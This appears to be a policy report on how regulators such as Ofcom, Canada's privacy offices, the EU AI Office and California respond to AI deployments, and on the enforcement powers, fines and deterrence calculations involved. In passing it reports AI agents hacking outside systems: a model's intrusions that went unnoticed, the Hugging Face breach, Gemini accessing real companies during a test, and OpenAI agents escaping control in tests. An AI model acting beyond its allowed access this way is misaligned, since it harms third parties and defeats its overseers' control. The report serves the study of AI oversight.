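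The starting date is debatable. The news site 404 Media reported in May 2025 that Grok would edit photographs of women to show them in underwear or bikinis. If that article counts as the first public warning, regulators had nearly eight months longer to respond than the January dates suggest.

Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to explain how it was protecting users. X answered on time, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12, seven days after its first contact (Ofcom, 2026). Indonesia and Malaysia had already banned Grok by then (ICT Business, *UK Opens Probe into X and Grok*). On January 15, X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. The ICO opened an investigation on February 3 into how X and xAI, Grok's developer, had used personal data.

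Ofcom's formal decision has taken far longer than X's first changes. In its October update, Ofcom said it had finished gathering evidence and would decide whether X had broken the law. If it thinks X has, it must first issue a provisional decision and let X respond in full. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision. X's measures may have been incomplete. Reuters' *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* describes tests in which Grok still generated sexualized images when users said outright that the subjects had not consented.

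Part of the problem lay outside Ofcom's powers. The Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography providers. When Grok posts an image on X, other users can see it and the Act applies. If someone makes the same image in the separate Grok app and nobody else sees it there, Ofcom cannot investigate its creation. After Ofcom approached xAI, now called SpaceXAI, the company blocked the app from generating images of real people in revealing clothes, and it later restricted pornography for British users. Ofcom asked for these changes but had no clear power to order them, so a less cooperative company could have refused.

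On September 9, Ofcom warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. The EU changed its law to ban certain AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, 342 days after the first posts in the AI Forensics study.

That is quick for legislation, and it was possible because a suitable bill was already in progress. The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on November 19, 2025, for other reasons, and legislators added the ban during negotiations. They agreed on the Omnibus in May, and it took effect on July 27, but companies had another 128 days before the ban applied. If the EU had needed a new bill, the ban would probably not have applied until well into 2027 or later.

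### The Canadian investigation of OpenAI

Canada's investigation began with a complaint that OpenAI had used somebody's personal information without consent. The federal privacy commissioner announced the investigation on April 4, 2023, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *AI innovation meets privacy regulation*. In May, the commissioner closed the complaint and opened a broader joint investigation with the privacy authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The joint investigation covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

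The four offices published their findings on May 6, 2026, three years after opening the joint investigation. By then, OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 (in July 2024) and GPT-4 (in April 2025). It had also released GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, none of which the offices had tested, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). To reach a decision while the older models were still in use, the offices would have had to finish within about 14 months for GPT-3.5 and about 23 months for GPT-4.

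OpenAI contested the offices' authority, arguing that it had no staff or premises in Canada before ChatGPT's release, that the laws did not cover answers people generated for personal use, and that British Columbia's office in particular lacked jurisdiction. The offices replied that OpenAI had a "real and substantial connection" to Canada, partly because it had paying users there.

The investigators questioned OpenAI employees in San Francisco, in Gatineau and online, and studied the company's written submissions. They tested the two models in the federal commissioner's laboratory from November 2023 to May 2024. After collecting their evidence, they sent OpenAI a preliminary report, met with the company several times and considered its reply. Two years passed between the end of testing and publication.

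The offices found that OpenAI had collected too much personal information, much of it sensitive, without valid consent. They also found that it had released ChatGPT without checking how accurate its statements about people were. OpenAI disagreed with most of this but changed several practices during the investigation. It built a filter that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in training data, and it now tests the accuracy of some biographical answers. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) lists further commitments, due in three or six months, with quarterly reports until OpenAI has met them all.

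Four regulators applied different laws to the same evidence and reached different conclusions. The federal commissioner considered the case conditionally resolved. British Columbia and Alberta considered it unresolved because their laws require consent that OpenAI cannot get for information copied from the web. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* shows that Quebec treated some issues as resolved and others, including consent, as unresolved. The federal commissioner can only make recommendations, so the time to a binding measure cannot be calculated at the federal level.

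The investigation was of some use even though the models were already gone. OpenAI made its changes while the case was open, so some Canadians benefited long before May 2026, although nobody can say how many of the changes OpenAI would have made anyway. The findings may also apply to later models that OpenAI developed in a similar way, but they came too late to protect the people whose data went into the two models. Canada's privacy commissioner said OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without fully addressing known privacy issues, and called for more modern privacy laws (Dufresne, 2026, *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*).

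### Where the time goes

Regulators could learn of the deployment almost immediately in these three cases, because Anthropic announced its model and anyone could use ChatGPT or see Grok's posts. When a model is used only inside a company, or an incident happens during testing, most of the delay can come before regulators find out. Anthropic itself did not notice one of its models' intrusions for about three months, and no regulator could have acted on it in the meantime.

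Deciding which regulator has jurisdiction takes longer when one product falls under several laws. In the Grok case, Ofcom dealt with what people saw on X and the ICO with the use of their photographs, but neither regulator's law covered part of the service. The Canadian offices avoided duplicate work by investigating together, but each still had to apply its own statute. A company can also challenge jurisdiction late in the process. The British courts were still dealing with Clearview's challenge more than three years after the ICO fined the company.

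How long an authority needs to gather evidence depends on what it has to prove. The AI Security Institute had been building hacking tests since 2023, so the government could describe Mythos Preview's abilities eight days after the announcement. The Canadian offices started testing about six months after they opened the joint investigation. Their question was also harder, since nobody can tell from a chatbot's replies whether its developer had consent for the training data. Prepared tests would shorten an inquiry into capabilities much more than one into a company's conduct.

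Hearing the company's side adds months, but regulators cannot skip it when the law requires it. It is also useful, since OpenAI used its reply to describe safeguards that the Canadian offices then took into account. The US government acted much faster in June. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, but said the security concern did not warrant the measure, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The government partly reversed the order after two weeks and lifted it after 18 days. Export controls let the government act quickly, but the argument over whether the order made sense came after customers had lost access.

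Writing new law is usually the slowest step. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added such rules during negotiations. The Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal and 44 months after ChatGPT's release.

### The pacing problem

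Legal scholars call the gap between technical and legal change the *pacing problem*. In a well-known version, Larry Downes argued in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change only incrementally. Gary Marchant, a law professor, examined the problem's causes in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert.

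Marchant distinguishes two causes. Legislators wrote many laws as if technology would not change, so the laws fit the products that existed at the time. Legislatures, agencies and courts have also become slower to revise those laws. The Online Safety Act is an example of the first cause. Parliament passed it in 2023 mainly with social networks and search engines in mind, and it does not fit well with chatbots that talk to one person at a time. The Canadian investigation is closer to the second, since the privacy laws covered ChatGPT but the offices took three years to apply them.

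The cases also show a limit to the theory, because broad existing laws let authorities start quickly, even with products that nobody had foreseen. Ofcom contacted X within two weeks of the earliest posts in the AI Forensics study, and financial regulators were discussing Mythos within days. The delay came later, between starting an inquiry and reaching a decision. A faster legislature would have closed the gap in Ofcom's powers over the Grok app but would have made little difference in the Canadian case.

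### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can change it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, the technology has become part of economic and social life, and control is "costly and slow". Regulators who acted fast enough would solve the pacing problem but not the Collingridge dilemma, because they would still lack evidence at the start.

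Collingridge's example is the motor car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Dust was a real nuisance that people could see and deal with. At the time, nobody could have predicted the car's later effects on cities and society with enough confidence to restrict it.

The second half of the dilemma does not always apply to software. Within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, X changed what Grok would do. It could do so because it controlled the servers and could alter the product for everyone at once. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot do this, since other people have copies. The choice of training data is also made early and hard to undo. OpenAI told the Canadian offices that it cannot currently remove particular personal information from a trained model. It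 can only block the information from appearing in answers and leave it out of future training.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can easily correct when they turn out to be mistaken, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. An AI regulator following this advice would favor deployments that the developer can withdraw, such as limited access to Mythos Preview, over publishing weights.

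### When waiting helps

Some delay can be useful, because early rules often rest on poor evidence. Legislators settled on the AI Act's compute threshold in 2023, for example, and a year later it would already have missed DeepSeek's highly capable V3 model. Had they waited, they might have chosen a better measure, but providers of the most capable models would have gone without specific EU duties for longer.

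The case of Anthropic's Mythos models also gives some support to waiting. By June, according to CNA, early fears that they would enable attacks seemed overstated. More than 100 security experts and executives told the US government that the models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that withdrawing them would hurt defenders. However, a US official told the Associated Press that in a test, Mythos had found weaknesses in highly secure government systems within hours. Finding a weakness is not the same as exploiting it, but an official who waited for an attack before warning banks would have warned them too late.

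How long a regulator should wait before adopting a rule depends partly on whether it can withdraw a mistaken one. Suppose a rule would save €10 million a month if it suits the problem and waste €20 million a month if it does not, and a six-month study would settle which. If the rule has a 60 percent chance of being right, adopting it now would lose an average of €2 million a month, so waiting is better. If the chance is 90 percent, adopting it now would gain an average of €7 million a month, or €42 million over the six months. If the regulator could drop the rule after the study, it should adopt it now. If the rule would be permanent, waiting would avoid a 10 percent chance of wasting €20 million a month after the study, or €2 million a month on average. Waiting would then be better only if the rule would stay in force for more than 21 months after the study.

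In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell object to the general case for waiting because demanding strong evidence before any regulation can block the rules that would produce the evidence, such as duties to document models and report incidents. Their objection is convincing for notification. A requirement to send a short notice about a new model is easy to meet and easy to abolish if it proves useless, whereas a ban or a licensing system can do much more damage if legislators get it wrong. The case for waiting applies to those heavier rules, and even there it assumes that regulators know about the models they are meant to study.

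## How a regulator can restrict or withdraw a model

The European Commission can tell a provider to take a general-purpose AI model off the EU market, although as of early December 2026 it had not publicly used this power. It can first talk to the provider, demand information, test the model or require better safeguards. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, contains the current wording of each power.

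### Dialogue and requests for information

The AI Office usually starts with "technical compliance dialogues", informal talks about how a provider assesses and reduces the risks of its models. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls these talks "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases the talks do not settle. The office began holding them in 2025, before it had the power to compel answers.

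The Act also lets the AI Office open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it formally requests information, access to a model or a change in what the provider does. This step is optional, so a provider cannot refuse a request just because no dialogue came first.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that the Act requires providers to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission sets the deadline for responding, and the Act contains no minimum or maximum. A provider's lawyers may send the answer, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

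### Evaluation with access to the model

After consulting the AI Board, the AI Office can evaluate a model under Article 92, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can do this if the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks at Union level, particularly after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

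Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the office's powers as escalating from requests for information to evaluation to measures. Most cases will probably follow that order. But the systemic-risk ground for evaluation does not require an earlier request for information, so the AI Office could go straight to testing a model that seemed dangerous.

The Commission can ask for access through an API (a connection that lets software use the model) or by "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The article does not mention model weights or versions with the safeguards removed. The Commission could argue that the phrase covers both, since safeguards can hide a model's abilities from testers.

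A provider might also face conflicting orders from two governments. An EU official acknowledged anonymously that delays like the one over Anthropic's Mythos could happen again, according to The New Indian Express. The newspaper linked that delay to US export controls. Article 101 now lets the Commission fine a provider that withholds access. If American law prohibited the provider from granting access, it could not comply with both governments, and a fine would not give the AI Office access to the model.

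### Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal and recall

Article 93 allows the Commission to request three kinds of measures:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it
- restriction of the model's availability on the market, its withdrawal or its recall

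The list omits Article 52, which contains the duty to notify, so the Commission cannot use the compliance measure in Article 93 to make a provider notify. It can still designate an unnotified model and fine its provider. The list also omits Article 55, which contains the duties to manage systemic risk, so the Commission must complete an evaluation before it can require specific safeguards.

Restriction and withdrawal have no such condition. The Commission needs to show only that the measure is "necessary and appropriate", so withdrawal, the harshest measure, formally requires less preparation than a demand for better safeguards. However, the Commission would struggle to defend the withdrawal of a widely used model in court without test results.

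The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal means preventing further supply, while recall means getting the system back from users, taking it out of service or disabling it. If the same meanings apply to models, a developer that runs a model on its own servers could do either by closing customers' accounts.

A provider can avoid these measures by offering commitments. If it does so during a structured dialogue about a model with systemic risk, the Commission can make the commitments binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behavior, without a finding that it broke the law.

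The rules guard against broken commitments more strongly for AI systems than for models. For systems, the AI Office can reopen a case if the company breaks a commitment, the facts change or the company gave misleading information, and it can fine the company for the breach. The articles on models contain neither rule. The Commission would be wise to write such conditions into each decision on model commitments.

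### How large the fines are

Commentators disagree about the maximum fine for refusing to give information. Mondaq puts it at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, while Christoph gives €7.5 million or 1 percent, and applies the same lower limit to refusing access to a model. The text of Article 101 supports the higher figure. It sets a single ceiling, 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a provider that intentionally or negligently:

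- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act
- fails to comply with an Article 91 request, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- fails to give access for an evaluation under Article 92

The lower figures probably come from Article 99(5), which covers misleading information given to national authorities and to the independent bodies that assess high-risk systems.

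For a company with more than €500 million in turnover, the higher limit is 3 percent of turnover. Christoph calculates that this would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A laboratory with large investments and no revenue could still face a fine of up to €15 million. Article 99 caps fines for small companies at the lower of the two amounts, but Article 101 has no such provision. The Commission would have to take a small company's size into account under the general requirement that fines be proportionate.

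Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The provider can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### The systems that the AI Office supervises

Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office has also been the only authority that enforces the Act against providers of two kinds of AI system. The first is systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider or another company in the same corporate group also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The second is systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, such as Grok on X. People can report suspected violations by these providers through a new online tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

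The same-provider rule has exceptions. National authorities still supervise AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, as well as systems for critical infrastructure and the courts. They also supervise systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

If a bank builds a customer-service agent on OpenAI's model, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. A national authority that cannot get information about the model behind a high-risk system can ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply it. If the authority suspects a violation in a system under the AI Office's control, the office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

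*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that this division can delay intervention, and that occasional oversight does not equip authorities to step in while an agent is acting. The Hugging Face breach supports this argument, since much of it took place within 13 hours, too quickly for regulators to coordinate a response by letter.

The AI Office's powers over these systems are stronger than its powers over models:

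| | General-purpose models | AI systems under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Request that the provider must answer | Simple request, which the company may decline, or a binding decision |
| Technical access | Through an API or other means, including source code | Access and explanations; source code of high-risk systems as a last resort |
| Inspections | No specific power | Remote or on site |
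| Preserving evidence | No specific power | Can order a company to keep data and documents |
| Daily penalties | Article 101 mentions them but sets no rate | Up to 5 percent of average daily turnover |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent or €15 million | 7 percent or €35 million for banned practices; 3 percent or €15 million for most other violations |

During an inspection, officials can interview anyone under investigation, as Mondaq notes. If national law requires a judge's permission to enter the premises, the judge may check whether the planned measures are arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is necessary. The procedure depends on courts and authorities in the member states, so officials could use it at an office in Dublin but not at one in San Francisco.

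Daily penalties address the risk that a company will pay an ordinary fine once and carry on. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, a daily penalty of 5 percent of average daily turnover is about €2.7 million. After 219 days of refusing to comply, the company would owe a total equal to the maximum fine of 3 percent of annual turnover.

The AI Office might be able to use these inspections to learn about models. It may use what it collects only "for the purpose of this Regulation", but that regulation includes the rules on models. An inspection of ChatGPT could uncover records about an unreleased model that OpenAI's staff use. But the inspection would have to concern rules that apply to ChatGPT itself. Until December 2027, when the main high-risk rules start to apply, those are mainly the transparency rules and the bans on certain practices.

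### The first requests in August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq dates the requests to August 29, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported them on August 26. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. She wrote about enforcement that weekend, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

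Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that requests about safety went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and requests about copyright and training data went to about twenty. Mondaq says that the copyright requests alone went to more than 30 companies, but Borak and The Star give that figure for all the requests together, which fits Virkkunen's numbers better. Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

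The safety requests covered how providers secure their models, work with outside evaluators and monitor use after release. The AI Office asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, Constantin reports. It also asked how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, and what they do with outside evaluators' recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarizes an interview with Virkkunen. The office attached guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

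The copyright requests went to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. Some other developers received no request because they had already been in close dialogue with the Commission, so a company could avoid a formal request by cooperating early.

The AI Office reportedly found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, but the Commission has not explained what was missing. TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI* reported that a Commission official said on July 31 that both companies would provide more details about their incidents and that the Commission would consider a more formal follow-up. The questions about containment and outside evaluation suggest that the Commission wanted to know how the companies test models in general, as well as what had happened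 in those incidents.

According to Mätzler, the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request. The rules for models don't distinguish simple requests from other requests, and Article 91 requires the provider to reply. A company that ignored the request because of its title would risk a fine of up to 3 percent of its turnover.

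The request went to about ten developers rather than only the two with known incidents, a choice that soon looked sensible. Soares reports that on September 18 Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a security test. Nobody has confirmed whether Google was among the developers that received the request.

The Commission says the rules have already forced providers to hand over information, but it has declined to describe what they provided. By December 4, which was 102 days after it sent the requests, it was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. It had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a measure under Article 93, binding commitments or a fine.

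### Older powers that worked quickly

Several regulators have stopped an AI product within days by using laws that predate the AI Act.

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority used Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which allows a regulator to limit or ban processing temporarily. It objected that OpenAI did not tell people about its use of their data and had no evident legal basis for using the data to train its models. It also cited false statements about people and the lack of an age check. The authority's president signed the order alone under an urgency rule, and it took effect immediately.

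OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. On April 11 the authority listed the changes it wanted by the end of the month, such as a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI made enough of them to restore the service on April 28, four weeks after the block. The order stopped only ChatGPT in Italy. Italians could still use Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, and the data already used to train ChatGPT's models stayed in them.

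The Italian authority could act alone partly because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time. Since February 2024, an Irish subsidiary has been responsible for OpenAI's European users, so the Irish authority normally leads. Other national authorities can still take urgent measures in their own territories, but only for up to three months.

The authority used the same power against DeepSeek on January 30, 2025, two days after asking the company what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. The two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek had replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority called this answer completely insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. It also objected that they had no EU representative and kept the data in China.

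The DeepSeek order achieved less than the one against OpenAI. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores the day before the order. People who had installed it could reportedly keep using it, and the website remained accessible. Anyone could still download the R1 model itself, and Microsoft had begun offering it on its cloud on January 29. The authority's complaint was about what happened to users' data, so it had no reason to object to a copy running on European servers.

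On December 14, 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without California's permit for testing autonomous vehicles. Uber said it did not need one because a person sat behind the wheel and had to monitor the car. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) disagreed and told Uber the same day to stop until it had a permit. When Uber refused, the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars on December 21, saying it had issued them improperly because Uber had not marked the cars as test vehicles.

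The DMV did not have to show that the cars were dangerous. The cars could not legally use public roads without registrations, and Uber took them off the streets that day. The order ended the San Francisco trial a week after the trial began, but Uber moved the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. Uber obtained its Californian permit in March 2017. In March 2018, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the governor suspended its testing there.

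The Commission has forced a quick withdrawal under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first submitting the risk assessment the law requires for such features. On April 22, the Commission opened proceedings and threatened a temporary ban on the rewards. TikTok suspended them two days later and, 105 days after the proceedings opened, made a binding commitment not to bring them back.

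The AI Act's articles on models do not include a comparable temporary ban. If the Commission wanted to restrict a model while still gathering evidence, it would have to use its full power to do so. A power to suspend a release for, say, 30 days would let it respond to an early warning and lift the suspension if testing showed nothing wrong. The DMV's approach would be hard to apply to models, because they do not need to be registered before they can run.

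### Models that a regulator cannot call back

Withdrawal works best when the developer runs the model on its own servers and sells access. If the developer has published the weights, the Commission can tell it to delete them from its website, but people who have downloaded the files still have them. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but somebody leaked them within about a week, and Meta's takedown requests could not remove every copy.

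After a model's weights are released, a regulator can still limit the damage by asking the large sites that host models to remove the files, acting against companies that build the model into products, and requiring safeguards in the developer's next release. These steps make the model harder for ordinary businesses to use. They would have little effect on a criminal with a private copy, so any serious evaluation has to happen before release.

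A provider outside the EU may ignore the Commission. Article 54 requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, and Mätzler says the AI Office now expects them to have done so. But a company that ignores this duty may have no European staff or assets, which would make a fine hard to collect. France ordered Clearview AI to pay another €5.2 million in 2023 because it had not shown that it was complying with the previous year's decision.

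Regulators can put pressure on companies that are easier to reach than the provider, such as app stores. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content after DeepSeek declined to remove it. Apple and Google then had to decide for themselves whether to drop the app. A provider based abroad may also agree to a modest demand. Italy's competition authority closed a case in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to warn users more clearly that its answers could be wrong.

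A regulator cannot withdraw a model from the market if the developer uses it only for its own work. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers such models. If it does, the useful measure would be mitigation, such as cutting the model off from the internet or from the company's training systems. Requiring mitigation would first take an evaluation of the model, and the AI Office may not know the model exists.

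Data protection law is better suited to models used only inside a company, since an authority can ban the processing of personal data whether or not anyone sells the result. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further and made companies destroy models. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app maker it accused of misleading users about facial recognition, required the company to delete the algorithms it had developed with users' photos. But this remedy depends on how a company obtained its data, so it would not apply to a dangerous model trained on lawfully obtained data.

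### When businesses depend on the model

The longer a model has been in use, the more its withdrawal harms people who have done nothing wrong. To study Italy's ChatGPT block, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries (*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, 2023). Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. The use of tools for getting around online blocks rose.

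The quick recovery suggests that a short interruption was tolerable in early 2023, although people evading the block may account for some of that recovery. An interruption would probably do more harm now, because companies have built models into software that runs without a human operator. While a programmer who loses a chatbot can still write code by hand, a company that uses agents to handle its invoices may have no staff left who know how to do it.

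A regulator can reduce these costs by choosing a narrower measure. It could stop new sales while existing customers look for a replacement, block the dangerous capability, or have the provider switch customers back to the previous version of the model. Switching back would be especially useful soon after a release, since many customers would have been using the older version a few weeks earlier, but it would not help if that version had the same flaw. Article 93 allows the Commission to restrict a model as well as withdraw it fully.

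### Whether to start with dialogue or compulsion

Dialogue can often change a product faster than formal proceedings. The Commission heard from OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents before the public did, when it could not fine either of them. Engineers may also explain more in a meeting than lawyers will put in a formal reply. Christoph points out that if talks lead to binding commitments, the Commission can get results without years of litigation. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and did not fine it until December 2025.

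A provider risks little by giving vague or incomplete answers in an informal talk, because the fines for misleading information apply to replies under Article 91. Dialogue also works best with companies that want to cooperate, and the copyright requests went to companies that had stayed away. Christoph warns that if early talks produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the office wants to avoid confrontation.

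Christoph also sees a case for sending early requests to every company that has signed the code of practice. The requests would show the office where companies are falling short before those shortcomings become accepted practice, and nobody could read a routine letter as an accusation. The Commission's early proceedings under the Digital Services Act led to no fines in the first year, but platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions.

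Political pressure could instead discourage the Commission from acting. The New Indian Express reports doubts about whether it is willing to confront AI companies, most of which are American, given the US government's anger at its earlier investigations. But the law firm WSGR notes that the European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights have both called for strong enforcement.

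A regulator has a much stronger case for compelling information early than for imposing restrictions early, because a mistaken request takes up some of a provider's staff time, while a mistaken withdrawal can interrupt thousands of businesses. The AI Office could send a formal request as soon as it learns of a serious incident or an unnotified model, and keep talking to the provider while it waits. If the talks failed and it had to justify a restriction in court, it would then have a dated record, backed by penalties for false statements.

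## How to design duties that developers will obey

A developer deciding whether to notify a regulator can weigh what it gains by staying silent against what it would lose if the regulator found out. The economist Gary Becker analyzed lawbreaking this way in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). This calculation helps show which notification duties are likely to work.

### When silence pays

Silence pays when

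G > p × (F + L)

G is the developer's gain from not notifying the regulator, such as avoiding a delay or keeping a project secret from competitors. The chance of detection is p, F is the fine, and L is everything else the developer would lose, including legal costs and customers.

Suppose a company gains $10 million by not notifying the regulator, and the chance of detection is 50 percent. Leaving other losses aside, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $0.5 million, a twentieth of the gain. The fine would be too small to deter silence even if detection were certain. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, a fine of 3 percent of turnover is $600 million, which deters silence once the chance of detection exceeds 10/600, or about 1.7 percent.

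A regulator can improve its chances of learning about an unreported model by using several channels. If insiders, outside researchers and customers each independently had a 20 percent chance of exposing the model, the chance that at least one would do so would be 48.8 percent (1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

The channels that expose unreported models are not independent. Reuters' article on the German wiki drew on both researchers and insiders, so one discovery helped another. More importantly, neither researchers nor customers can access a model that stays inside the company. Suppose half of all unreported models are public and half are internal, and each of three channels has a 40 percent chance of exposing a public model and no chance of exposing an internal one. Each channel exposes 20 percent of models on average, but together they expose only 39.2 percent, all of them public. In this example,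 a developer that knows its model is internal faces an expected fine of zero, however large the maximum.

### The fines in four laws

California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the fine applies to failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident or breaking the developer's own safety framework. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly. In the example, the expected fine under the original maximum would have matched the gain only if detection were certain.

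National Law Review notes that private parties have no right to sue over a violation. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but the fines in this section apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer could ignore the duty without risking one.

The maximum penalty applies to each violation. At a 50 percent chance of detection, California would need to win the maximum for more than 20 violations to outweigh a $10 million gain. A developer that skipped its quarterly summaries on internal models for five years would commit exactly 20 violations.

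New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At the example's 50 percent chance of detection, a repeat violation would have an expected cost of up to $1.5 million. Kwon and Casper point out that the law also lacks SB 53's protections for whistleblowers, which could make detection less likely. Under Illinois's SB 315, with the same chance of detection, staying silent would still be cheaper for the developer if a single fine were less than $20 million.

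The EU AI Act is much stronger on paper, because its fines can reach 3 percent of a large company's worldwide turnover. But the Commission rarely has reason to impose the maximum. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6 percent of turnover. If the Commission fined the company with $20 billion in turnover a tenth of the AI Act's maximum, or $60 million, the chance of detection would have to exceed 17 percent to deter it from staying silent. If the company also had an even chance of persuading a court that the Act did not cover its model, the chance of detection would have to exceed 33 percent.

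A judge may be reluctant to uphold a fine scaled to turnover, because it can seem out of proportion to a missing form. A daily penalty would be easier to defend. At $200,000 a day and a 50 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty would reach $10 million after 100 days. A daily penalty also gives a developer that has missed the deadline a reason to notify late, whereas under a single fixed fine it may have nothing to gain by coming forward.

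### Enforcement by the states

As of early December 2026, no state appears to have brought a public action under a frontier AI law for failing to notify or report. New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force. California's is, but the state said the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The size of SB 53's fine for an unreported incident therefore made no difference for that breach.

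On November 16, 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company under other laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, and that the company told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that not all of these incidents were attacks on outsiders.

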